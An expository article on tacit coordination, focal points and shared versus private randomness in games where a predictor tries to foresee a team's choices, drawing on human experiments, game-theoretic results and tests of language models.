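# Robust coordination among learning agents when opponents exploit predictable conventions

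## Coordination, focal points and the opponent who predicts them

Agents (people, companies or computer programs) have to coordinate without communication when each must choose on its own and all of them do well only if their choices fit together. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd face this problem, and so do two robots whose radio link has failed. Agents often solve it by choosing the option that stands out or by repeating what worked before. Both habits make them predictable, which is harmless while everyone around them wants the coordination to succeed but can do great harm when an opponent gains from guessing what they will do. Research on that situation comes from game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), experiments with people, multi-agent reinforcement learning (in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared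 environment) and, more recently, tests of language models.

### A game with too many solutions

Two players each name one side of a coin without hearing the other's choice. If they name the same side, each wins a prize worth 1. Otherwise, neither wins anything. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
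| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *coordination game*: the players gain by making their choices fit, and they can do so in more than one way. What a player should do depends entirely on what she expects of the other. Her *best response* is the choice that pays most against a given behaviour of the others. Kets, Kager and Sandroni (2022), in *The Value of a Coordination Game*, write this as a threshold. Let u₁₂ be a player's payoff when she takes option 1 and the other takes option 2, and so on for the other cells. Option 1 is then a best response exactly when she gives the other player at least the probability

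ρ = (u₂₂ − u₁₂) / (u₁₁ − u₂₁ + u₂₂ − u₁₂)

of choosing option 1 too. For the coin, ρ is one half.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both players naming heads is one equilibrium, and both naming tails is another. In a third, the players use a *mixed strategy*, a rule for choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Each tosses a fair coin and names the side that comes up, and neither can gain by doing something else because either side matches half the time. This equilibrium has an average payoff of one half, while the other two have a payoff of 1.

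The table gives no reason to choose heads over tails, because swapping the two labels leaves the game unchanged. Classical game theory therefore cannot tell the two pure-strategy equilibria apart, as Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*. With n equally good options, purely rational players would match with probability 1/n, a prediction that Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, take from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

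Unequal prizes do not fully solve the coordination problem in theory. In one of the games that Isoni and colleagues ran, the players earn £11 each if they match on one option and £10 each if they match on the other. By the formula above, the better option is a best response only for a player who thinks the other has at least a 10 in 21 chance of choosing it, and the same is true for the other player. Real people choose the bigger prize, and they are right to, but the theory can justify that choice only by assuming that each player thinks the other is likely enough to make it.

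### Conventions and focal points

So something other than the payoffs has to determine which equilibrium the players choose. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2008), in *On the Role of Non-equilibrium Focal Points as Coordination Devices*, repeat the economist Peyton Young's list of ways players might settle on one equilibrium. It may be more reasonable than the others from the start, it may be more conspicuous, or precedent may lead players to expect it. Precedent is the usual source of a *convention*, a regular way of choosing, such as driving on the left, that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. Conspicuousness produces a *focal point*, or Schelling point, which is an option that people or agents converge on without communicating because it stands out.

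In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Schelling introduced focal points with the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store. He cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, and so on without end. They can find each other by going to a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

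Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he called an unscientific sample. When asked to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails, so two of them picked at random would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When asked to divide $100 into two piles to match a partner's division, 36 of 41 made two piles of $50. That gives a match rate of at least 76%, compared with about 1% for random choices among whole-dollar splits. When told to meet a stranger in New York without agreeing on a place or time, an absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling suspected that people chose the station partly because they were in New Haven, Connecticut.

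To stand out, a place must also be the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who went to a crossroads each chose a different one.

Later experimenters confirmed these informal results under controlled conditions and with real money, as Bardsley and Ule note. For a recent version, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), researchers split 301 people in the United States into three groups and asked them twelve open questions (name a city, a colour, a letter of the alphabet). People who only had to give a valid answer agreed with a randomly chosen member of their group 14% of the time. The rate was 31% among those who could earn a bonus by matching and 4% among those who could earn it by differing.

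Most of the twelve questions have no definite number of possible answers, so the averages are hard to compare with chance. The questions about letters and months are the two exceptions. Among people paid to match on a letter, 73% wrote "a". Based on the answer counts, two of them would agree at least 53% of the time, compared with 3.8% if they chose among the 26 letters at random. For months, the figure is a little over 21%, compared with 8.3% by chance. November was the most common choice among people paid to match, with 36% of the answers. In the group with no reason to match, only 11% named it, about as many as named April or May. The experiment took place on 24 November 2025, so the most likely explanation is that people trying to match a stranger used the date.

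How people do this remains in dispute. One explanation is that each player picks the best response to a partner she assumes is choosing at random. Another, known as team reasoning, is that she asks what the two of them should do and then does her part. Bardsley and Ule tested these explanations against each other with a game in which each player names a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount; if they differ, both lose the larger of the two. Against a random partner the best choices are 2 and 3, while the best result for the pair comes from both choosing 10. The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning, with some variation between players that neither explanation accounts for. A player who reasons as a team member does not hedge, so anyone who can work out what is best for the pair can predict her choice.

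### What a player can get without trusting anyone

A focal point helps a player only if the other player also follows it. Without that cooperation, an agent or a team can still count on its *secured payoff*, or maxmin value, which is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do. In a matching game with n options and a prize of 1, Ballestero and colleagues prove that a single player can secure exactly 1/n. If she picks uniformly at random, she matches with probability 1/n whatever the other player does. She cannot guarantee more, because if the other player also picked uniformly at random, her average payoff would be 1/n whatever she chose.

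For the letters of the alphabet, the secured payoff is 3.8% of the prize, while the focal point yields more than half. The difference depends on the partner's goodwill and on the partner finding the same things obvious. Schelling remarked, in a passage that Kets and colleagues quote, that traditional theory assigns no "value" to such a game, since nobody can work out by pure reasoning how well people will do at it.

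Private and shared randomness affect a team very differently. *Private randomness* is a draw that only one agent sees. Two players who each follow their own coin are impossible to predict, but they match only half the time. With *shared randomness*, both players see the same draw. If they follow the same coin, they match every time and still land on heads and tails equally often. The mixed equilibrium assumes private draws, as Sinishaw and colleagues explain, so it is the natural benchmark for agents without a common signal.

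Players can earn much more by sharing a coin flip than by randomizing separately. In another of Schelling's puzzles, player A gets $3 and player B gets $2 if both say heads, the amounts swap if both say tails, and a mismatch pays nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each player names the side that pays her more with probability 3/5, so they match 48% of the time and earn $1.20 each on average. If both followed one shared coin, they would always match and average $2.50 each. A random draw that all members of a team can see but an opponent cannot is called *shared secret randomness*.

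### Who is doing the predicting

The clues that help a partner anticipate a choice are mostly available to outsiders too. An outsider can also see that "a" comes first in the alphabet and that it is November. If she tried to guess the letter written by one of the participants paid to match, she would be right 73% of the time by always guessing "a". The participants matched each other less often than that because a partner sometimes wrote a less popular letter, such as "e".

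Matching pairs are even easier to predict, because more than 98 in 100 of them would match on "a". Call two or more agents that share one payoff and choose separately a *team*, and an opponent that guesses the team's next choice and gains when it is right a *predictor*. In the matching game with a predictor, the team scores when its members choose the same option and the predictor guesses another. Pairs of these participants would score in fewer than one round in a hundred, while two people picking letters at random would score in almost four. The participants faced no predictor, and people choose differently when they know that someone is looking for them, so the comparison measures the loss from habitually choosing "a" only for a team that does not adjust.

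Opponents can also predict the conventions of language models, and with less effort. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models to match each other's answers, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time on average, and two different models agreed 53% of the time. An opponent without access to the team's model could therefore put the same question to a different model and predict the team's answer correctly about half the time.

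Whether an agent benefits from being predictable thus depends on what its predictor wants. The table gives three small games that differ in what the predictor wants. The first number is the payoff of the agent being predicted, and the second is the predictor's payoff.

| | Both heads | Both tails | Different sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same interests:** coordination game | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Opposed interests:** matching pennies | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
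| **Partly opposed interests:** battle of the sexes | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

*Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* (Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein, 2010) describes a program trained to guess which of several equally good options a person would choose, so that it could choose the same one. The learning algorithm was told whether each option came first, lay in the centre, was extreme in some way or differed from the rest. This raised the rate of correct predictions by 40 to 80% over ordinary classifiers. The people in these games had the same interests as the program, so they could only gain from being predictable, but an opponent could use the same classifier against them.

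In matching pennies, one player wins when the coins match and the other when they differ. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses the game to test whether language models can randomise, because in its only equilibrium both players choose heads half the time, at random. An opponent can exploit any bias towards heads or tails. If people chose heads as often as Schelling's respondents did in the plain coin game, an opponent who always guessed heads would win 86% of the time.

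Cases where interests are partly opposed are harder to judge. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to match but disagree about where, and the disagreement weakens focal points. Schelling's $3 and $2 puzzle has this form. Of his respondents, 16 of 22 in A's position and 15 of 22 in B's chose heads, so randomly paired players would match 58% of the time, compared with 75% when the prizes were equal. In a 2008 study, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked people to imagine choosing between the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street, with a reward for matching a partner. Isoni and colleagues report that in the study's two-option games, a payoff difference of as little as 2% was enough to push coordination below the level of random choice.

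A player can also benefit from being predictable. Schelling asked people to imagine two parachutists, A and B, who must meet but dislike walking. A knows where B is, but B does not know where A is. Most people in B's role chose to stay put, and virtually all in A's role chose to walk the whole way. B avoids walking because A can predict that B will stay and has no better option than to walk to B.

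A team that faces a predictor has to coordinate and compete at the same time. Its members share the same interests and want to be able to predict each other, but the predictor has opposing interests and observes the same behavior. A cue that everyone can see, such as the date or the result of the last round, helps both sides equally. To match each other's choices without being predicted, the members need information the predictor lacks, and the simplest example is a random draw that they share and keep secret.

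## Designing a game that penalises the obvious choice

To study this conflict, a designer needs a game that penalises the team's obvious choice, whichever option that is. The simplest way is to add an opponent who guesses what the team will choose. A fixed fine on one option is not enough, because if the team is fined for matching on heads, tails becomes the obvious side, and the two members can settle on it as safely as they used to settle on heads.

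### The rules and their arithmetic

The *matching game with a predictor* has two team members, one predictor and m options. All three players choose at the same time, without communicating. The table gives the team's payoff, and the predictor gains whatever the team loses.

| | Predictor names the members' option | Predictor names another option |
|---|---|---|
| **Members match** | −c | 1 |
| **Members differ** | 0 | 0 |

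The penalty c applies to a match that the predictor foresaw. It can be zero, in which case the team doesn't score for that match. The values below are calculated from these rules, not measured in an experiment.

Suppose the members follow a convention, such as always taking the first option, and the predictor guesses it with probability q. The team then collects 1 with probability 1 − q and pays c with probability q, which gives an average of

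1 − q(1 + c).

Against a predictor who knows the convention, q is 1 and the team gets −c in every round.

The members can also choose at random. To find what this secures, assume the worst: the predictor knows their probabilities and lacks only the outcome of the draws. Let each member pick privately, with equal probability, among the same k options. They match with probability 1/k. They match on the very option that the predictor named with probability 1/k², and each time that happens the team gets −c instead of 1, a loss of 1 + c. The average is therefore

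1/k − (1 + c)/k² = (k − 1 − c)/k².

A larger k makes the predictor less likely to guess correctly, but it also makes the members less likely to choose the same option. In the formula, the two effects balance at k = 2(1 + c), so the best number of options is the whole number at or near that value, provided the game has that many.

If the members share a secret draw over all m options, they always match, and the predictor is right one time in m. They secure

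1 − (1 + c)/m.

No plan for matching can guarantee more, because every match earns this average against a predictor who guesses uniformly at random. When c exceeds m − 1, the average is negative, and the members do better by deliberately mismatching. One can always take the first option and the other the second, which gives a payoff of 0. A designer who wants the team to try to match should therefore keep c below m − 1.

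Here are two small versions of the game, with a predictor who knows the team's plan:

| | Convention | Private randomness | Shared secret randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 options, c = 0** | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **4 options, c = 1** | −1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

In the second version, the members have to use all four options. If they randomised over only two, they would match half the time, but the predictor would catch half of those matches, and with a penalty of 1 the gains and losses would cancel out.

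### A convention that the predictor may know

Without a penalty, members who randomise separately can never secure more than 1/4, however many options there are, even though extra options give the predictor more to search through.

To prove this, suppose the two members choose option i with probabilities pᵢ and rᵢ, and let sᵢ = √(pᵢrᵢ). The chance of a match on option i is then sᵢ², and the sᵢ add up to at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The predictor names the option where a match is most likely, which is the one with the largest sᵢ. Call that value s. The team keeps only its matches on the other options, where sᵢ² is at most s × sᵢ. Since the remaining sᵢ add up to at most 1 − s, the team keeps at most s(1 − s), which is never more than 1/4. The team reaches that limit if each member tosses a separate fair coin to choose between the same two options. With a penalty c, the same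 reasoning gives a limit of 1/(4(1 + c)), so the 1/8 in the table is also the best possible.

Extra options raise the value of a shared secret. With the 26 letters of the alphabet and no penalty, a shared draw secures 25/26, or 96%, while separate draws over the whole alphabet secure 25/676, less than 4%. If the members agree beforehand to use only "a" and "b" and each tosses a coin to choose between them, they secure 25%. Even if the predictor knows about this agreement, they do almost seven times as well as with separate draws over the whole alphabet. A public convention is therefore worth having even against a perfect predictor, as long as it only narrows the options and leaves the final choice to chance.

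In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) give a general recipe for replacing a shared plan with private ones. One member picks each option as often as the plan would have assigned it to her, and every other member picks uniformly among the options the plan ever assigns him. For two members with m options each and payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove that the team keeps at least 1/m of the payoff the shared plan guaranteed. In the alphabet game the team keeps exactly 1/26, because the recipe spreads both members over all 26 letters. A team that relied on this recipe would therefore never find the two-letter agreement.

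### Harder targets and larger teams

In several published games the team has a harder task, because its members must all choose the one option that the opponent's choice determines. With two options this makes no difference, because avoiding one means choosing the other. In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021), a team receives K if both members copy the opponent's move, left or right. The team averages K/4 with separate draws and K/2 with a shared signal, the values in the first row of the table above.

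*Quantum Solution of Coordination Problems* (Huberman and Hogg, 2003) describes a game of rock-paper-scissors with two allies on one side. The allies score 1 if they make the same choice and it beats the opponent's, and 0 otherwise. When each ally randomises independently, they match a third of the time and win a third of those rounds, for an average score of 1/9. With perfect coordination, they average 1/3.

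If the allies agreed to drop an option and use only rock and paper, for example, the opponent could always play paper, which beats rock and ties with paper, and the allies would never win. By contrast, in the plain matching game with three options and no penalty, two members who mix privately over two of the options secure 1/4, and a shared secret draw secures 2/3. A designer who wants to test whether people can find a useful public convention should therefore use the matching game, because allied rock-paper-scissors has none.

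The loss from having no shared secret can grow quickly with the size of the team. Basilico and colleagues call the ratio between the payoffs a team can secure with and without a shared secret the *price of uncorrelation*, and prove that its maximum is m^(t−1) for a team of t members with m options each. The ratio reaches this maximum in a simple game where every member has to name the opponent's option. The team succeeds with probability 1/m if its members share one random draw, and with probability 1/mᵗ if they draw separately.

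Some cases fall between having one common source of randomness and having none. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) considers three team members and an opponent called the Devil. Each of the four says heads or tails, and the team wins if all four match.

| Who shares a source of randomness | Team's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/8 |
| Two members share one, the third is alone | 1/4 |
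| Each pair shares its own source | about 0.278 |
| All three share one | 1/2 |

The third row is surprising. Each member sees two random numbers between 0 and 1, one in common with each teammate, and no number is visible to all three. In the best plan, a member says heads if both of her numbers are at least 0.347 and tails otherwise. All three say heads when all three numbers are high, which has probability 0.653³, or about 0.278. All three say tails when at least two of the numbers are low, because then every member sees at least one low number. This has the same probability, so the Devil gains nothing by favouring either side. A more natural-looking plan, in which each member says heads if her two numbers add up to at most 1, wins only 1/4 of the time, no more than when the third member is alone. Brice and colleagues give 1/6, but all three say heads if all the numbers are at most 1/2,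 which has probability 1/8, or if one is larger and each of the others is small enough that its sum with the larger one is at most 1, which has probability 1/24 for each of the three numbers. The total is 1/8 + 3 × 1/24 = 1/4.

Larger teams seem to need few of their sources. With four members and a separate source for every pair, Brice and colleagues find a best value of 1/4, which the team reaches by splitting into two pairs and ignoring four of the six sources. With five members, the best value is about 0.139, which the team reaches by splitting into a pair and a group of three. They conjecture that splitting into pairs, with one group of three when the number of members is odd, is always best in this game, and they have checked this for teams of up to seven.

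Such values are useful benchmarks, but they become hard to compute as a game grows, which is a good reason to begin with a game whose values can be written on one line. If the whole team shares its randomness, it acts like a single player, and standard linear programming finds the best plan, although the number of joint plans grows exponentially with the number of members. Without shared randomness the problem is much harder, and Brice and colleagues show that deciding whether a team can reach a given payoff is harder still when the pattern of sharing is arbitrary.

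### Who commits first, and where the secret comes from

All these values assume that the opponent can respond to the team's plan. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, shows how much this assumption matters. In the two-option game, the team secures 1/4 if it has to fix its probabilities first, but 1/2, without randomising, if the opponent has to fix its probabilities first and the team learns them. In a game between two single players with opposed interests, the order would make no difference, by the minimax theorem. It matters here because two members who randomise separately cannot reproduce every plan that a single player could carry out.

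The same holds for the matching game with any number of options. If the predictor commits first, both members take the option it is least likely to name and secure 1 − (1 + c)/m, as they would with a shared secret. When several options tie, any convention for breaking the tie works, because the predictor can no longer react to it. The members therefore don't need a shared secret if the experimenter uses a predictor with fixed, published probabilities.

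If the predictor can react, a designer who wants the team to have a shared secret must supply one. Farina imagines the members putting written plans in separate envelopes and drawing one just before the game. They can do this at a distance by feeding a common signal, such as the time on a clock, into a random number generator. The predictor can read the clock too, so the team's only secret is the rule that turns the time into a plan. Huberman and Hogg point out that with any shared generator, the opponent may discover the seed (the number that starts the sequence) or the pattern in the output. If one ally instead tosses a coin and sends the result to the other, the opponent may detect or jam the message.

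One proposal uses pairs of entangled photons, particles whose measurements agree however far apart they are. Each ally measures one photon at the moment of choosing, so there is no earlier record of the choice for the opponent to find. In a laboratory game, an experimenter can produce the same payoffs by showing both allies the same random number on a private screen, so the photons are useful only when the team has nobody it can trust to do that.

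### Penalty size and the predictor's accuracy

A convention can be the right choice even against a predictor. Its payoff is 1 − q(1 + c), which a team without shared randomness should compare with the payoff it can guarantee by mixing privately. The table makes this comparison for three penalties, assuming the game has enough options for the best mix.

| Penalty c | Best private mix | It secures | A convention pays more if q is below |
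|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 options | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 options | 1/8 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 8 options | 1/16 | 0.23 |

With no penalty, a team should keep its convention as long as the predictor is right no more than three-quarters of the time. With a penalty of 3, it should abandon the convention once the predictor is right about a quarter of the time. Raising the penalty lowers the team's payoff whether or not it keeps the convention, but lowers it much more if it does.

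An outsider with a different language model could reach a q of roughly one half on the matching questions of Ballestero and colleagues. A team that always matched on its convention would then average 1/2 with no penalty, twice what private mixing secures. With a penalty of 1 it would average 0, and mixing over four options would be better. This comparison slightly understates how well mixing does, because such a fallible predictor may also name options that the mixing team never uses. But q tends to rise over repeated rounds as the predictor sees more of the team's choices.

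For a team that shares a secret, the threshold for q is 1/m regardless of the penalty. The team's convention beats the secret draw only if the predictor does worse than chance.

The thresholds also show that teams can behave differently and get the same score. In the two-option game, a team whose members toss separate coins matches half the time and averages 1/4 against a good predictor. A team that always matches by following a fixed convention averages the same if the predictor guesses the convention three times in four. To distinguish such teams, an experimenter should record how often the members match and how often the predictor names the matched option, as well as the score.

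The loss from a mismatch matters as much as the penalty. In *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, Orzech and Rinard (2023) study agents who travel across a road network while interceptors raise the cost of certain roads. Their simplest example has m separate roads of equal length, one interceptor who adds a toll α to one of them, and a team that pays once for each road it uses. If the agents share a random draw, they all take the same road and pay 1 + α/m on average. If two agents each pick a road independently at random, they use 2 − 1/m different roads on average, which multiplies their expected cost by 2 − 1/m, a factor that stays below 2 however large the toll.

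Orzech and Rinard attribute the modest ratio to the finite toll, which lets the interceptor slow the agents but not stop them. The matching game with a predictor also has a finite penalty, yet a shared secret there is worth four times as much as private mixing when there are four options and c = 1, and the ratio can grow as options and penalty increase together. The difference is that agents who take separate roads still arrive, though they incur the cost of a second road, while members who mismatch get nothing.

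The road example also has a range of small tolls for which the obvious choice is right. Orzech and Rinard's own cost rule implies this, although they state that picking roads uniformly is the best the separate agents can do for any positive toll. If both agents always take the same known road, their cost is 1 + α, which is less than the cost of picking uniformly whenever α is below m/(m − 1). With ten roads and a toll of 1, for example, the predictable team's cost is 2 and the randomising team's is about 2.1.

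### Shuffling the labels

A designer can also remove a focal point instead of punishing it. If the options differ only by their place in a list, shuffling the list changes the result of the rule "take the first", and the new result depends entirely on who sees which order. The payoffs below are again for play against a predictor who knows the rule.

| Who sees the same random order | What "take the first" pays |
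|---|---|
| Both members and the predictor | −c |
| Both members only | 1 − (1 + c)/m |
| Nobody: each player has a separate order | (m − 1 − c)/m² |

In the middle case, where both members see one shuffled list and the predictor sees another, the shuffle is itself a random draw that only the team shares. Even the most obvious rule then becomes unpredictable, so the experimenter has given the team the solution, perhaps unintentionally. In the last case, where each member sees a different order, even a shared secret number is useless because "the third option" means something different to each of them. The members then have no way to arrange a match, although the payoff for one is unchanged.

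Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, shuffled the order of the answers in a set of multiple-choice matching questions that had no predictor. They ran each question 30 times under each of three random orders. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then fell back on the first option. Two players who do this with differently ordered lists match only by chance. Shuffling removes only the focal points that depend on position, because the answers keep their names and players who choose by meaning can coordinate as well as before.

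Removing the names as well leads to the problem of *zero-shot coordination*, in which separately trained agents must work together the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes it as tacit coordination without the labels that a shared background makes meaningful. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) sets out a version in which agents from one training run do not know the labels that agents from another use.

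Even this does not remove every convention. The 2021 paper shows that the best learning algorithm for the problem still breaks ties arbitrarily. Because all the agents come from the same algorithm, its tie-breaks can work as a convention between them. The paper therefore suggests letting developers agree on high-level ideas but not share code, parameters or random seeds. This matters more in a game with a predictor, because an opponent who obtains the code also learns how the agents break ties.

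In *A rendezvous-evasion game on discrete locations with joint randomization*, Lim (1997) studies a spatial version in which two players try to meet while an enemy searcher hunts them. When the locations are identical and the players have no common names for them, no place stands out as a meeting point. As in the matching game, the searcher makes a predictable meeting dangerous, but here the players can also use their movements over time to find each other.

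Names can alter behaviour even where they should be irrelevant. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models in a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and can either signal it for free with a lamp or pay to reveal it to her partner. When they changed the two signals from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light" but kept the payoffs the same, OpenAI's GPT models paid to reveal the animal more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, did so less often. Translating the instructions into German also shifted the models' choices. An experiment that uses a single wording may therefore measure the effect of particular words, and a designer who wants to measure the effect of the predictor should repeat the game under several sets of names.

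### Rewarding difference instead

A game can also penalise the obvious choice without a predictor, by rewarding players for choosing differently from each other. Ballestero and colleagues present this *anti-coordination game* alongside the matching game. With n options, a player who picks uniformly at random secures an expected payoff of (n − 1)/n, or 96% for the letters of the alphabet, without relying on a partner's goodwill or a shared secret. When the game rewards matches instead, she can secure only 1/n.

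With two options, players can secure exactly one half in either game, and the games are indistinguishable in a theory that ignores labels. For real players they are very different. Two strangers can solve the matching game by both thinking of heads. That focal point is an obstacle in the other game, where, as Ballestero and colleagues point out, the players have no way to decide which of them should take tails unless they have different names or roles to go by.

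The anti-coordination game tests only whether players can avoid an obvious choice, while the matching game with a predictor also requires them to match on a different one. Two copies of a program that always gives the same answer earn 1 every round in a plain matching game and 0 every round in the anti-coordination game. In the matching game with a predictor, they lose the penalty c every round if the predictor runs a third copy.

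## What people and language models choose when the obvious option is dangerous

Suppose both team members avoid "a" because the predictor expects it, and both choose "q" because it seems the least obvious letter. The predictor can reason the same way and guess "q". The team members could return to "a" because everyone now expects them to avoid it, but the predictor can anticipate that too, so each step of reasoning gives them a reason to reverse the previous one.

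Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, begin with a real case of this regress. After someone poisoned the Ukrainian presidential candidate Viktor Yushchenko, a commentator argued that a government would never try to kill an opponent at a meeting with its own officials. A game theorist would reply that if investigators believe this, such a meeting is the place to make the attempt.

Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022), in *Coordination and Sophistication*, distinguish reasoning about other players that settles on one choice from reasoning that never does. In a plain coordination game, a player who starts from "we both say heads" finds that heads is the best response to heads, so further thought changes nothing. If her opponent instead wants to guess her choice, thinking one step further always gives her a reason to change any definite choice.

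A lone player can avoid being predicted by choosing at random, but team members who each do this separately often fail to coordinate. Most experiments have studied either prediction by an opponent or coordination between partners, but not both. In hide-and-seek games, an opponent tries to predict a single player, while tacit coordination games involve partners without an opponent trying to predict them. The word game Decrypto is an exception because opponents listen to the clues that teammates give each other.

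### Counting steps or thinking as a team

*Level-k reasoning* is one account of where people stop reasoning about each other's choices. It starts from an imagined naive player, level 0, who takes whatever stands out. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Crawford and Iriberri note that estimates from many games put most people at levels 1 to 3, so the naive player is mainly someone other players imagine. *Team reasoning*, in which each player does her part in what is best for the pair, has no such levels.

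In a plain matching game, level-1 reasoning and team reasoning often lead to the same option. They differ when an option stands out but few people would pick it for its own sake. A level-1 player chooses what she thinks her partner would pick without trying to match, while a team reasoner looks for the option that is most clearly distinct from the rest. To separate the two, the economist Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues gave people in Amsterdam and Nottingham lists of options under three instructions: pick one, guess what a partner picked, or try to match a partner who is also trying to match. If people reason at level 1, they should give much the same answers under the second and third instructions.

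Aharon and colleagues reuse these results as a benchmark for language models. They measure agreement with an index that is 1 when players match as often as they would by chance and 2 when they match twice as often. In Amsterdam, people scored 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating, and the coordinators shifted towards the one option that lacked something all the others had. This pattern fits team reasoning. In Nottingham, the scores were 1.98 and 2.18, a much smaller gap, which is consistent with level-k reasoning. People seem able to reason either way, depending on the question.

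A predictor would widen the difference between the two accounts, as an example derived from the definitions, not from an experiment, shows. Suppose that level-0 players always choose "a" and that the team incurs a small penalty when the predictor foresees a match. A level-1 member expects both her partner and the predictor to choose "a". Choosing "a" would therefore incur the penalty, while any other letter would score nothing because her partner would not match it. She avoids "a", but has no reason to prefer "b" to "q". Two members who reason this way choose at random among the other 25 letters and match in about one round in 25. Further reasoning does not help them, because nothing singles out one of those 25 letters.

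A team reasoner would look for the best plan for the pair, which is for each member to toss a coin to choose between the same two letters. Obvious letters are useful here because both members will think of "a" and "b" without agreeing on them first.

### Hide-and-seek with four boxes

*Naive Strategies in Competitive Games* (Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller, 1995) studied people playing against an opponent who tries to predict their choice. One player hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A, A. The other opens one box and wins if the prize is there. The B stands out by its label and the two end boxes by their position, so the third box, the "central A", is the least conspicuous. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each box with probability 1/4, and the seeker finds the prize a quarter of the time.

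Crawford and Iriberri give the choices of 53 hiders and 62 seekers:

| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiders** | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| **Seekers** | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |
| **Equilibrium** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Hiders most often put the prize in the inconspicuous third box, and seekers looked there even more often. A randomly chosen seeker would find the prize 32% of the time. A seeker who knew the hiders' frequencies and always opened the third box would find it 40% of the time. Hiders could have held any seeker to 25% by choosing a box at random, so they did worse by avoiding the obvious boxes than they would have by ignoring the labels.

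The pattern held across 1,184 choices in six versions of the game, including rows labelled A, A, B, A and 1, 2, 3, 4. In two versions, the hidden object was a mine that the seeker wanted to avoid, so the hider gained from a match. In those versions, hiders chose the inconspicuous box more often than seekers did. The choice therefore seems to depend on whether a player wants to match, not on whether they hide or search.

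Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that the players were hardly thinking strategically and simply avoided the ends. But this leaves open why the player who wants a match goes to the third box more often than the player who wants to avoid one. Crawford and Iriberri can explain the difference with level-k reasoning. They assume a naive player who favours the conspicuous boxes, the ends even more than the B, and then work upwards:

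| Level | Hider chooses | Seeker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | central A | either end |
| 2 | B or central A | central A |
| 3 | any box but central A | B or central A |
| 4 | either end | any box but central A |

Level 5 repeats level 1, so the reasoning cycles through four levels. The best fit has 19% of players at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. With those shares, 35% of hiders and 44% of seekers would be expected to choose the central A. Across all six versions, 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose it.

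This is a good fit, but a flexible model can fit a handful of percentages without being right. An equilibrium model in which hiders and seekers have built-in, unequal feelings about conspicuous boxes fits slightly better. Crawford and Iriberri prefer their own model partly because it predicted first moves better in a different game, designed by Barry O'Neill. Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo-Arjona and Robert Sugden later objected that no single naive player can explain how people treat the same labels in hide-and-seek, matching games and games where both players want to differ. Crawford (2018) answered them in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*. The most damaging evidence is probably in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model* (Wolff, 2017), which reports four experiments that measured which boxes people find salient instead of assuming it. Crawford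 and Iriberri's model no longer explained the choices with any of the four measures.

The hiders' frequencies are stable enough for a predictor to exploit without settling this dispute about their cause. Practice does not remove every such pattern. In *Hide and seek in Arizona* (2003), people played a simple hide-and-seek game repeatedly, and their choices still departed from equilibrium in ways that depended on their role.

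### Partners who want slightly different things

Focal points can also fail without an opponent, as in the study with the two Chicago skyscrapers, where slightly unequal prizes pushed matching below chance. If players had merely ignored the labels, matching would have fallen only to chance. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, suggest a level-k explanation. In a simplified example, Ann earns a little more at the Sears Tower and Ben a little more at the AT&T Building, and a naive player goes where their own prize is larger. At level 1, each expects the other to be naive and goes to the other's preferred building, so they miss each other. At level 2, each expects the other to switch buildings and stays at their own favourite, so they miss again. In this example, players meet if they are one level apart but not if they are at the same level.

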